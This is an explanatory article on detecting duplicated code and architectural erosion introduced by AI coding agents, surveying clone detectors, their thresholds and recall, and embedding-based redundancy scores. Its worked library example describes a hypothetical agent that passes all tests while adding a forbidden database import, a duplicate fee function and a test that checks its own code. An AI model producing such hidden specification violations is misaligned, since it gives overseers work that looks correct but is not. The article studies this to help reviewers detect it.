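# Measuring architectural erosion caused by AI coding agents with code clone detection

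## Coding agents, duplicated code and software architecture

Code clone detection is the automatic search for pieces of code that are identical or similar by some stated measure. Maintainers use it to find copied code because a correction to one copy has to be made in all the others. Architectural erosion is the growing gap between the structure a program's designers intended and the structure of the code as built. Both ideas predate AI coding by decades, and Perry and Wolf (1992) named architectural erosion in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*. They are relevant to AI because language models now write a good deal of code with little supervision. A model can complete its task and pass every test while adding a second version of an existing function or connecting two parts of the program that the designers wanted to keep apart.

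Coding agents are commonly used, at least in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and commits that credit an agent. By its conservative estimate, about 72% of 12,794 projects started after late August 2025 had such traces, compared with 26% of older projects. A trace does not show how much of the code the agent wrote. The new projects are also disproportionately about AI tools, so the 72% figure is probably too high for software in general.

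### How a change enters a program

A public library might use a small program to keep track of its loans. The program consists of functions, named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result. One function might take the date a book was due and the date it came back, and return the late fee. A file of related functions is a module, and a folder of modules is a package. The library's program has three packages: the interface (screens and emails), the domain (the rules of lending, such as what a late book costs) and storage (the code that reads and writes the database). A module has a dependency on another module when its code imports or calls code in that module. Dependencies have a direction, so the interface can depend on the domain without the domain depending on the interface.

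The code is kept in a repository, which the glossary of the code-hosting site GitHub compares to a project's folder and which also stores each file's revision history. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, with a record of who made it. Programmers usually work on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, and then open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the branch into the main version. Reviewers look at the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, while a process called continuous integration builds the program and runs its tests.

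A test runs code with known inputs and compares the result with the expected one, so it can catch wrong results but is poor at catching bad structure. Two functions that duplicate the same fee calculation will both pass if the fee is correct. A function that fetches the right date by a route the designers ruled out will also pass. Code review can miss duplication too, because a diff shows the lines that changed. If a new function repeats one in an untouched file, the diff doesn't show the original.

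### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task with little human input. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, instructions and limits. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found the same seven subsystems in some form in each: the main loop, the link to the model, tools, memory management, safety controls, sub-agent coordination and a way to add extensions. The simplest of the eleven has about 100 lines of code. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop, tools, context and control.

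*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message, and by then it may have edited many files.

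The prompt grows with every step, and each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. An agent in a large repository therefore works from the parts it has opened and what remains of its earlier reading.

How a coding agent chooses which files to open may affect whether it duplicates code. None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied searches code with embeddings, which are numerical representations that place texts of similar meaning close together. They rely on text search, file-name patterns, parsers and instruction files. Suppose an agent is checking whether the library's program can already calculate a late charge, and searches for "late". It will not find a function called `overdue_fee` unless it tries another word or happens to open the right file.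 This could plausibly lead to duplicated code, but the study does not demonstrate that it does, because it compares how developers built the harnesses and does not measure what the agents produce. A capable agent may well try the other word, since it can search as many times as it needs to.

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical path from task to merged change. A user assigns the agent an issue, a written request for a fix or a feature. The agent researches the repository, drafts a plan and edits the code on a branch. It works in a temporary environment where it can run the tests and linters (programs that check code against rules without executing it). Then it opens a pull request. The repository's owner can supply files of custom instructions about coding standards and practices, which might be one way to give the agent design rules.

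*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code between February and April 2025 with an equal number that the same developers made without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the others went in without revision. These figures suggest that a large share of agent-written code entered projects unchanged even with early tools, and later models are much stronger. In a hand-classified sample of merged pull requests, 18.8% of the agent's involved work on tests, against 4.5% of the others, so an agent sometimes writes some of the tests that its own code has to pass.

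Some teams have made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small OpenAI team built in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex produced about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo describes human attention as the scarce resource. People could review the pull requests but did not have to, and other agents did most of the reviewing.

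### Intended architecture, erosion and drift

A program's intended architecture is the structure, including the dependency rules, that its designers want the code to follow. Its implemented architecture is the structure the code actually has. Li, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding software architecture erosion*, reviewed 73 studies and found that the intended architecture is also called planned, as-designed or prescriptive, and the implemented one concrete, as-built or descriptive. They add that the intended architecture can change as new requirements appear, so the structure the designers want now may differ from the one in the original documents. This complicates measurement, because everybody may have since accepted a dependency that violates an old diagram.

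Perry and Wolf distinguished two ways a program can go wrong as it changes. Architectural erosion comes from violations of the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls from a building. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture, when people add things without regard to the plan and the design loses coherence and clarity. Drift tends to make a system hard to adapt, while erosion can cause failures. Drift also makes erosion more likely, because an obscure architecture is easier to violate. *Warnings* (2022), a study of how reviewers comment on violations, keeps the distinction and describes drift as introducing design decisions that the intended architecture does not include but that do not directly violate it.

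Many later writers have dropped the distinction. In *Architectural Degradation* (2025), Ahmad, Su and colleagues traced definitions through 108 sources from 1992 to 2024. The earliest definition was a violation of the architecture. From 2009 authors also counted any divergence between the planned and implemented structure, by 2011 a gradual decline in quality, and most recently measurable properties such as how tightly the parts depend on one another. "Erosion", "decay", "degradation" and "aging" became more or less interchangeable. Developers also use "erosion" loosely. In *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), one interviewee described it as losing the original blueprint until the boundaries are no longer knowable, and another developer complained that new features become harder to add without breaking something.

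Because the term is used loosely, two studies can both report erosion when one has counted forbidden imports and the other has measured a rise in complexity. The broad sense, a growing gap between the intended architecture and the code as built, covers both violations and drift, so it helps to check which of them the researchers measured. Li and colleagues reserve the term for a lasting decline and exclude design rules broken temporarily in one or two versions. Under their definition, a single bad import is a violation, and violations become erosion when they accumulate and persist.

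Lopopolo describes the problem first-hand in code that agents wrote. Codex copied existing patterns in the repository, including poor ones, and the code drifted. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then moved to fixed layers with permitted directions of dependency, which linters enforce, and a stated preference for shared utility packages over new helper functions. Lopopolo considers the approach successful so far but does not know how coherent such a codebase will remain over years. The post is evidence that one experienced team took the problem seriously, but it does not measure erosion and so gives little indication of the problem's size.

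### Two faults in a lending library

The library's one firm design rule is that domain code must not import storage. *Presentation Domain Data Layering*, an essay on the martinfowler.com site, describes this arrangement as a common variation on the usual three layers. It is meant to let programmers test the lending rules without a database, and replace the database without changing those rules. Interface code may use both packages, so it loads whatever the domain needs and passes it in. The rule appears in the project's design notes, but no automatic check enforces it.

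The domain package already has a function that computes overdue fees, in cents:

```python
# domain/fees.py (already in the repository)
DAILY_RATE = 25
MAX_FEE = 1000

def overdue_fee(due, returned):
    days = max(0, (returned - due).days)
    return min(days * DAILY_RATE, MAX_FEE)
```

It also has a function, `reminder_text`, that composes the email to a borrower with a late book. This function receives the loan's number, the book's title and today's date. A librarian asks a coding agent to show the fee in the email, and the agent changes the file as follows:

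```python
# domain/reminders.py (after the agent's change)
from storage import database        # forbidden dependency

def late_charge(loan_id, today):    # duplicate of overdue_fee
    late = (today - database.due_date(loan_id)).days
    if late <= 0:
        return 0
    return min(late * 25, 1000)

def reminder_text(loan_id, title, today):
    fee = late_charge(loan_id, today)
    return f"{title} is overdue. Fee so far: ${fee / 100:.2f}"
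```

All tests pass, and the librarian gets what was requested. The old tests of `overdue_fee` pass because the agent did not change that function. The agent also adds a test that puts a sample loan into a test database and checks that the email for a book four days late mentions $1.00.

`late_charge` duplicates `overdue_fee`. It gets the due date in a different way and hard-codes the numbers 25 and 1000, but it returns the same fee for any loan. If the library lowers its charge to 20 cents a day, a programmer might update `DAILY_RATE` and the test beside it, but not `late_charge`. The desk would then charge 80 cents for a book four days late, while the email would still give the fee as a dollar. The agent's test would still pass because it checks for a dollar.

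The import line at the top of the file is the forbidden dependency. Composing a reminder now requires a database, and moving to a new database may require editing the lending rules. A shorter change would have avoided both faults. The interface code that sends the emails could have loaded the due date and passed it to `reminder_text`, which could then have called `overdue_fee`.

In Perry and Wolf's terms, the import is a violation and so contributes to erosion. The duplicate fee function is strictly drift, because none of the library's rules forbids it, but it would be a violation in a project with a written rule in favour of shared helpers, like the one at OpenAI. How serious each fault is also depends on the program. A second fee function hardly matters in a script that the library will discard next month.

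The example raises three questions. The first is whether a tool can find and count such faults. Clone detectors sort copies into four types by how much they differ from the original, and conformance checkers compare a program's dependencies with the ones its design allows. But a copy as altered as `late_charge` is hard to detect, and a dependency is only wrong if it breaks a rule that somebody has made explicit. The second question is whether agents commit these faults more often than people do. People also rewrite functions that they failed to find and take shortcuts to the database, so a count from agent-written code means little without a comparison. The third is whether the counts would help an overseer. The librarian asked for a fee in an email, but the library also wanted a single fee rule and a domain package free of database code. The agent broke those two requirements and no test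 detected it, so these are hidden specification violations. A measure that pointed a reviewer to this change would be useful, provided that it did not also flag many harmless ones.

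## Detecting copied code

A clone detector needs a rule for when two pieces of code count as copies before it can find a second fee function in the library's program. *SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) sets out the four types of clone that most researchers use. Type-1 clones are identical except for white space, layout and comments. Type-2 clones can also differ in names and in literal values, which are numbers and text written directly into the code. Type-3 clones can also have a few statements added, removed or changed, but they still look alike. Type-4 clones, also called semantic clones, do the same thing but do not look alike.

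Here is the library's fee function with one clone of each type:

```python
def overdue_fee(due, returned):            # the original
    days = max(0, (returned - due).days)
    return min(days * DAILY_RATE, MAX_FEE)

def overdue_fee(due, returned):            # Type-1: layout and comments
    days = max(0, (returned - due).days)   # never negative

    return min(days * DAILY_RATE, MAX_FEE)

def late_fee(deadline, today):             # Type-2: new names
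    n = max(0, (today - deadline).days)
    return min(n * RATE, CAP)

def fee_after_grace(deadline, today):      # Type-3: an added statement
    n = max(0, (today - deadline).days)
    n = max(0, n - GRACE_DAYS)
    return min(n * RATE, CAP)

def fee_by_counting(deadline, today):      # Type-4: a different method
    fee = 0
    while deadline < today and fee < 1000:
        deadline += timedelta(days=1)
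        fee += 25
    return fee
```

Clones of Types 1 to 3 are classified by how the code is written, so they may behave differently. For example, `fee_after_grace` does not charge for the first few days, so it returns a lower fee than the original. Type 4 clones are classified by what the code does. `fee_by_counting` returns the same fee as the original as long as the rate is 25 cents and the cap is $10.

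Sajnani and colleagues note that there is no agreement on where Type-3 ends and Type-4 begins. The agent's `late_charge` is near that border. It still subtracts one date from another and caps the result, but most of its lines differ from the original's.

### Comparing lines of text

NiCad compares functions as lines of text. Roy and Cordy's *Adventures in NICAD* (2018) describes it as the first detector aimed explicitly at Type-3 clones. According to their paper *NICAD*, the tool first parses the source files and extracts every function. It then strips the comments and prints each function in a standard layout, which removes Type-1 differences. It can also spread one statement over several lines, so that a change to part of a loop's header doesn't make the whole header count as different. Users who want to catch renamed copies can have NiCad replace names with a placeholder before the comparison.

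The comparison itself looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of lines that occur in both functions in the same order. Any line outside that list is unique to its function. For each function, NiCad then computes

dissimilarity = unique lines ÷ total lines × 100

and reports the pair as clones if neither figure exceeds the threshold.

With every name replaced by `x`, the original and `fee_after_grace` look like this:

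```
overdue_fee                fee_after_grace
def x(x, x):               def x(x, x):
x = x(0, (x - x).x)        x = x(0, (x - x).x)
                           x = x(0, x - x)
return x(x * x, x)         return x(x * x, x)
```

All three lines of the original occur in the copy, so the original's dissimilarity is 0%. One of the copy's four lines is unique, so the copy's dissimilarity is 25%. The pair therefore counts as a clone at a threshold of 30% but not at 20%. Without the renaming step, no lines match and both figures are 100%. NiCad's users usually set the minimum length to six lines, in which case the tool ignores both functions, whatever the threshold.

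`late_charge` is harder to catch. Even if `x` replaces every number as well as every name, the copy shares only its first and last lines with the original. One of the original's three lines is therefore unique (33%), as are three of the copy's five (60%). A threshold of 60% would catch the copy but also match any two five-line functions that take two arguments and have one other line in common.

NiCad compares lines in order, so it can miss a copy with rearranged statements. It can also miss a copy inside a longer function. Roy and Cordy give the example of an 18-line function and an edited copy with ten extra lines. Only 22% of the original's lines are unique, but 50% of the copy's are, so NiCad misses the pair at a 30% threshold. Comparing smaller blocks instead of whole functions helps find such copies but requires many more comparisons.

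The number of comparisons is the main factor in how long detection takes. A program with *n* functions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of functions roughly quadruples the number of pairs. NiCad skips pairs whose lengths differ too much for them to count as clones. With a 30% difference threshold, it compares a ten-line function only with functions of seven to thirteen lines. It also sets aside a function once it has matched it to another. On an 11,000-line program, these shortcuts reduced 15,500 possible comparisons to 581. *Tuning Research Tools for Scalability and Performance* (Cordy and Roy, 2011) describes further improvements, including keeping the code in memory and abandoning a comparison as soon as too many lines differ. These improvements cut the search for function clones in the Linux kernel from seven days to 33.5 minutes.

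### Comparing tokens

A token is one of the smallest units of code, such as a name, a number, a keyword or a bracket. *CCFinder* (Kamiya, Kusumoto and Inoue, 2002) describes a method that turns all of a program's files into a single sequence of tokens. The method adjusts the sequence by rules specific to the programming language and replaces the names of types, variables and constants with a special token. It then searches for repeated stretches using a suffix tree, an index in which these stretches share a branch.

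The running time of this search grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code, as long as the clones don't get longer. On a PC of the time, CCFinder took about three minutes to search 570,000 lines of Java for clones of at least 30 tokens. CCFinder still detects a copy if its variables are renamed, but an added statement splits the match in two, and CCFinder reports each part only if it is long enough. When Sajnani and colleagues inserted artificial Type-3 clones into Java, C and C# programs, CCFinderX, a later version of the tool, detected none of them.

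SourcererCC, the detector that Sajnani and colleagues built, disregards the order of tokens. It treats each function as a bag of keywords, names and literal values and counts how many tokens two bags share. Functions A and B are clones if

shared tokens ≥ θ × the number of tokens in the larger function,

where θ is usually 70%. By this rule, `late_charge` has 20 tokens and would need to share 14 of them with `overdue_fee`. It shares five (`def`, `days`, `0`, `return` and `min`).

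SourcererCC ignores the order of statements, and an added statement has little effect on matching in a long function. It can miss renamed copies because it compares names exactly as written. Even `late_fee`, which differs from the original only in its names, shares just six tokens with it, and a match requires eleven. Sajnani and colleagues chose to leave names unchanged to avoid false matches. Renaming is probably less of a problem in longer functions, where a copy tends to keep more of the original's tokens.

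To reduce comparisons, SourcererCC sorts the tokens in each function from rarest to most common and indexes only the first few. Suppose two functions have five tokens each and must share four to count as clones. If the two rarest tokens in one function don't include either of the two rarest in the other, the functions cannot share four, so the tool doesn't compare the rest. With this and a second filter, SourcererCC searched 250 million lines of Java on one workstation in four and a half days.

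### Comparing syntax trees

A parser can turn code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure. For example, a loop becomes a node with branches for its starting value, condition and body. In *DECKARD*, Jiang, Misherghi and colleagues compare two detectors that search such trees for similar parts.

The older of the two is CloneDR, by Baxter and colleagues. It computes a short code, or hash, for each subtree, sorts the subtrees into buckets by their hashes, and compares those in the same bucket. Its measure of similarity is

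2H ÷ (2H + L + R),

where H is the number of nodes that two trees share, and L and R are the numbers of nodes found only in one tree or only in the other. If two trees share 20 nodes and have one and four nodes of their own, their similarity is 40/45, or 89%. The buckets reduce the work, but in the worst case it still grows with the square of the program's size.

Deckard counts how often each kind of node occurs in a subtree and treats the list of counts as a point in space, which avoids comparing trees directly. Jiang and colleagues give the example of two loops that fill an array, one with zeros and the other with empty strings. Their counts are identical, so both loops map to the same point. A small edit changes only a few counts and moves the point a short distance. Deckard then uses a family of hash functions that tend to give nearby points the same value, and looks for clones among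 points with equal values. Its worst-case running time grows faster than the size of the program but more slowly than the square of that size.

Tree comparison handles renaming and small edits well. It works less well when the copy uses a different construct for the same step, as when the agent wrote an `if` statement where the original calls `max`. Deckard also counts nodes without recording their arrangement, so it can match unrelated code that has a similar mix of nodes.

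Sajnani and colleagues timed several detectors on random samples of Java code of increasing size, on a 2015 workstation with 10 GB of memory available:

| Lines of code | SourcererCC | CCFinderX | Deckard | NiCad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15 s | 21 s | 1 min 34 s | 21 s |
| 1 million | 1 min 30 s | 2 min 18 s | 1 h 12 min | 4 min |
| 10 million | 32 min | 29 min | out of memory | 11 h 43 min |
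| 100 million | 1 day 13 h | 3 days 6 h | – | refused to run |

When the code grew from one million to ten million lines, NiCad's running time rose about 175-fold and SourcererCC's about 21-fold. This increase hardly matters for a single project of ordinary size, since most of these tools finish in minutes. It matters more for studies of agents, which may have to search thousands of projects or every commit in a long history.

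### Thresholds and minimum lengths

Six lines and 30% dissimilarity are common settings for NiCad. The documentation of *Open NiCad*, a public version of the tool, gives 30% as the default. *A Study on Code Clone Lifecycles in Pull Requests* (Uchoa, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) used both settings to search for clones in agents' pull requests.

SonarQube, a commercial program that checks code quality, uses a different rule. In Java, a duplicated block has at least ten successive duplicated statements, according to SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics* for the 2026.5 release. In most other languages, it has at least 100 successive duplicated tokens spread over at least ten lines. SonarQube ignores differences in indentation and text strings. The documentation doesn't mention ignoring differences in names, so a copy with changed names presumably doesn't count.

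The agent's `late_charge` has five lines and about 40 tokens, which is below both minimums. An exact copy of the three-line `overdue_fee` would also fall below them, so an agent could paste that function into twenty files and neither tool would report it at these settings. SonarQube's rule applies to stretches of code, not single functions, so it would detect a copy of a whole file of such helpers. But both tools would miss isolated short duplicates, such as a small helper function that an agent can rewrite faster than it can find the original.

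When Sajnani and colleagues searched their 250 million lines of code, they raised the minimum from six lines to ten because they expected a six-line minimum to produce an unmanageable number of clones and thought short clones were more likely to be spurious. Even with the ten-line minimum, they found 146 million pairs.

The threshold also has a large effect on the count. In the Linux kernel, Cordy and Roy found 3,281 pairs of cloned functions with no differences allowed, 10,907 at a threshold of 20%, and 20,017 at 30%. Jiang and colleagues varied several of Deckard's settings on a Java library of about 2.4 million lines. The number of cloned lines ranged from 204,263 to 1,943,777, or roughly 8% to 80% of the library.

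Duplication density is the share of a codebase's lines that belong to detected clones. SonarQube computes it as duplicated lines divided by all lines, for the whole project and separately for new code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses a duplication density as one of its outcomes for projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. A density of 8% means little without the detection settings, and densities from different tools are not comparable. A change in density under fixed settings is more informative, though it still misses any copied code the settings exclude.

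### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of reported clones that are real, and recall is the share of real clones that the detector reports. A detector that reported only one obvious copy would have perfect precision but very low recall, while one that reported every possible pair would have perfect recall but almost no precision.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because people can check a sample of the reports. Sajnani and colleagues drew 390 pairs at random from the two million SourcererCC reported, and three experts judged 355 of them to be real, a precision of 91%. Many of the false reports were tests that checked different behaviour through similar sequences of assertions. Uchoa and colleagues checked NiCad's reports on agents' pull requests and judged 214 of 227 clones to be real, or 94%. Precision also depends on the tool's settings. Sajnani and colleagues cite a precision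 of 89% to 96% for NiCad on artificial clones, but warn that it could fall to around 60% with heavier normalisation.

Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing which clones the tool missed. Checking every pair by hand is impractical, since even Cook, a small program, has almost a million pairs of functions. An early benchmark used clones that existing detectors had reported and people had confirmed. Later work found this benchmark unreliable for newer tools. It could not include any clone that none of the older tools had reported.

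Another way to test a clone detector is to plant clones for it to find. Sajnani and colleagues copied 250 functions in each of three languages, made one typical edit to each copy, such as renaming a variable or deleting a line, and inserted the copies at random places in other programs. They used fifteen kinds of edit and ten places per function, which produced 37,500 known clones per language. SourcererCC found all of them, and NiCad found at least 98% in every language. But each planted clone had only one edit, and real copies often have many.

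BigCloneBench uses real code. Its makers searched 25,000 Java projects for functions that perform particular tasks and validated the matches by hand. Two functions that perform the same task count as a clone pair, and the pair's type depends on how similar the two are as text once layout and names no longer count. The labels multiply quickly under this scheme, because 1,000 functions for one task make almost 500,000 pairs. The version that Sajnani and colleagues used has 48 tasks and about eight million pairs. They measured the following recall:

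| Type and similarity | Pairs | NiCad | SourcererCC | CCFinderX | Deckard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | 35,787 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Type-2 | 4,573 | 100% | 98% | 93% | 58% |
| Type-3, 90–100% similar | 4,156 | 100% | 93% | 62% | 62% |
| Type-3, 70–90% similar | 14,997 | 95% | 61% | 15% | 31% |
| Type-3, 50–70% similar | 79,756 | 1% | 5% | 1% | 12% |
| Type-3 or Type-4, under 50% similar | 7,729,291 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

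NiCad and SourcererCC both required 70% similarity in this test, and their recall fell sharply below that level. `late_charge` shares two lines out of five with the original, or 40%, which would put it in the bottom row. These tools are good at finding code that was copied and lightly edited. An agent that writes its own version without seeing the original may well produce code that differs more from it than a lightly edited copy would.

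The figures come from Java code for a few dozen tasks, so recall could be different in Python or in code written by agents. The labels are also open to dispute. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) points out that the benchmark penalises a detector for correctly leaving out a pair wrongly labelled as a clone. This problem is greatest among the least similar pairs, so it mainly affects claims about Type-4 detection. The same paper warns against using BigCloneBench to measure precision, because most possible pairs are unlabelled. Some researchers still do so, and *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025), which reports both precision and recall, maintains that the known flaws do not affect its evaluation.

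### Tools in use in 2026

Researchers still choose NiCad, which is 18 years old. *Unveiling Code Clones in the Eclipse IIoT Software Ecosystem* (2026) considered newer detectors and found that they mostly offered speed at a scale the study did not need. It also says NiCad has up to 100% recall "across all clone types", which is an overstatement given the bottom rows of the table above. Uchoa and colleagues picked NiCad partly because the alternatives they tried covered fewer languages or detected only Type-1 clones. NiCad does not label clones by type, so they had to label them by hand.

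SourcererCC is now used mainly as a baseline. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Abstract Syntax Tree Patterns for Algorithm Recognition* (2026) compares its method with published results for SourcererCC, NiCad and two other detectors. Its availability may be part of the reason SourcererCC is still used, since *Detecting Essence Code Clones* notes that many published detectors are not open source.

CCFinder and Deckard are now more useful for their methods than as working tools. Kamiya's project page for *CCFinder* (2005) was last updated in March 2005, and the archived release of *Deckard* (2011) is from February 2011, although work on either may have continued after those dates. SonarQube is the clearest example of a maintained product, with documentation for a 2026 release.

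Some researchers now run older and newer methods side by side. *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) combines NiCad with four other detectors, including one that searches by embeddings and one that prompts a language model.

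## Detecting the same function written in different code

A coding agent that has not read an existing function has no text to copy, so any duplicate it writes will probably be a Type-4 clone. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul recount in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* that Carter and colleagues defined a Type-4 clone in 1993 as a functionally identical clone whose author might not know that the original existed.

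Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expect language models to produce mostly Type-4 clones, whereas people often copy and paste. This is plausible, but they infer it from how language models generate text and do not count the clones of each type. An agent can also copy code it has read.

### Why no program can decide equivalence

Two functions are functionally equivalent if they return the same output for every input. No program can decide this for all pairs of functions. If one function returns 0 immediately and another runs a program P and then returns 0, the two are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops. A program that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved is impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

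Many individual pairs are still decidable. For example, a programmer can prove in a few lines that `late_charge` and `overdue_fee` give the same fee for any loan. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiBench* that existing equivalence checkers focus on specific domains, such as database queries.

Requiring strict equivalence would also miss some duplicates. `overdue_fee` takes two dates, while `late_charge` takes a loan number and a date, so they are not strictly equivalent even though the library needs only one of them. Practical methods use weaker evidence: matching outputs on a sample of inputs, similar data flow, similar embeddings, or a language model's judgement that both functions do the same job.

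### Running both functions on the same inputs

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *HyClone*, describe a detector for Python that combines a language model with execution. The model first reads each pair and judges whether the two functions are clones. If it answers no, HyClone checks the answer by running them:

1. The model writes a set of inputs for each function.
2. HyClone runs each function on its own inputs and discards any input that causes an error.
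3. It runs both functions on both sets and computes, for each set, the share of inputs that give matching outputs.
4. It reports a clone if both shares are at least 80%.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 751 pairs of Python functions, with 16 inputs per function:

| Model | Recall, reading only | Recall, with execution | Precision, reading only | Precision, with execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
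| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 81% | 53% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 58% | 85% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235b | 68% | 85% | 53% | 49% |

Running the code revealed many clones that the models had missed, but about half of the reported pairs were wrong, possibly because some functions return the same value for most inputs, so unrelated functions can match by chance. With GPT-4o-mini, going from one input to 50 cut false reports from 190 to 102, but recall fell from 90% to 74%.

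*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one differing output proves two functions are not equivalent, while matching outputs on a sample leave open whether they differ on other inputs. HyClone also discards inputs that cause errors, so it can miss differences in how two functions handle bad data.

The main practical difficulty is getting the functions to run. HyClone gives both functions the same arguments, so `overdue_fee` would receive a loan number where it expects a date, and crash. HyClone would then miss the duplicate unless the model had recognised it by reading the code. A tester could save a loan in a test database, then pass its number to `late_charge` and its due date to `overdue_fee`, but somebody would first have to work out that these two inputs correspond. Functions that send emails or delete files also need an isolated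 environment.

### Comparing program dependence graphs

A program dependence graph has a node for each statement. A data edge joins two statements if one uses a value the other computes, and a control edge joins a condition to the statements whose execution depends on it. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, the first paper on semantic clones, by Gabel and colleagues in 2008, defined them as functions whose dependence graphs contain matching parts.

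The graph ignores the order of statements that don't depend on each other, so it can match a copy with rearranged statements or with unrelated statements mixed in. Both are hard to match line by line. The graph works less well when the copy computes the result in a different way. The graph of `overdue_fee` has a data edge from the line that computes `days` to the line that returns the fee. The graph of `late_charge` has a similar edge, but it also has an `if` statement with control edges to two `return` statements. The two graphs share only two nodes and one edge, which a great many functions contain. `fee_by_counting` computes its fee in a loop, so its graph differs from both.

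Newer detectors feed information from the graph to a neural network instead of looking for exact matches. FA-AST adds control and data edges to a syntax tree, and GraphCodeBERT is a pretrained code model that uses data flow. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested these and twelve other detectors before and after rewriting one function in each pair. They used 51 kinds of rewrite that preserve behaviour, such as renaming variables, turning `for` loops into `while` loops and inserting code that has no effect. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

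On Java solutions to Google Code Jam problems, the rewrites cut FA-AST's F1 score from 99.0% to 43.5% and GraphCodeBERT's from 94.8% to 11.8%. On a set of C programs, FA-AST's score fell from 94.6% to 77.5% and GraphCodeBERT's from 99.3% to 64.9%. CodeBERT, which reads code as tokens without data flow, lost less than GraphCodeBERT on the Java solutions but more on the C programs, so using data flow did not consistently reduce the loss. The combined rewrites are more extreme than anything an agent would normally write, since few programmers replace `5` with `5+0` or add a loop that never runs. The results show that these detectors depend heavily on the form of the code, but not how much accuracy they would lose on agents' code.

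### Comparing embeddings

An embedding represents a piece of code as a vector, a list of numbers, and related pieces should get nearby vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but for the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

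The model needs to process each function only once, and comparing the resulting vectors takes little compute. A detector can also skip most comparisons. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) embedded every function left after filtering and used an approximate search to retrieve only each function's nearest neighbours.

Embedding models differ in which programs they place close together. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simple classifiers could use the vectors from 14 models to identify the kind of algorithm a program uses and who wrote it. Models that preserved more about style and structure tended to be worse at capturing function. A high similarity may therefore partly reflect a shared style. This could matter for agents' code because agents often imitate the code around them.

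There is also no universal threshold. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested one embedding model on six datasets of functionally similar code and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) reports results for different models at a fixed threshold of 0.8. One model correctly classified 31% of clones and 84% of non-clones, while CodeBERT correctly classified 93% of clones but no non-clones. The models embedded model-written descriptions of the functions rather than the code itself, so the exact figures may not carry over to code.

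Embeddings can distinguish clones from non-clones very well with a suitable threshold. On the same six datasets, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that a random clone pair scored higher than a random non-clone pair at least 99% of the time. But several of these datasets consist of solutions to programming problems, and their non-clone pairs solve different problems. Functions in one project often handle the same data in similar ways, so clones there are probably harder to tell from non-clones.

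### The Max Redundancy Score

Huang and colleagues turned embedding similarity into a score for a whole pull request, which they used to compare agents' pull requests with people's. They embed every function that the pull request adds and every function that was already in the repository. The Max Redundancy Score is the highest cosine similarity between any new function and any existing one:

MRS = max over new functions f of ( max over existing functions g of cos(v(f), v(g)) )

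Here v(f) is the embedding of f. Suppose an agent adds `late_charge` and a function that formats an amount in dollars, and the repository already has three functions. The similarities below are invented for illustration:

| New function | `overdue_fee` | `reminder_text` | `due_date` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `late_charge` | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| `format_dollars` | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The highest value is 0.81 in the first row and 0.47 in the second, so the pull request scores 0.81. The average of all six values is 0.40. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because a single serious duplicate can cause maintenance problems, and an average would hide it among harmless functions.

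However, the maximum similarity score tends to rise with the number of comparisons. A pull request with ten new functions has ten times as many chances of a high score as one with a single new function, and a large repository offers more possible matches than a small one. Comparisons between groups of pull requests therefore need to account for pull request and repository size. The score also doesn't measure the number of duplicates, since a pull request with one copy and a pull request with twenty can both score 0.81.

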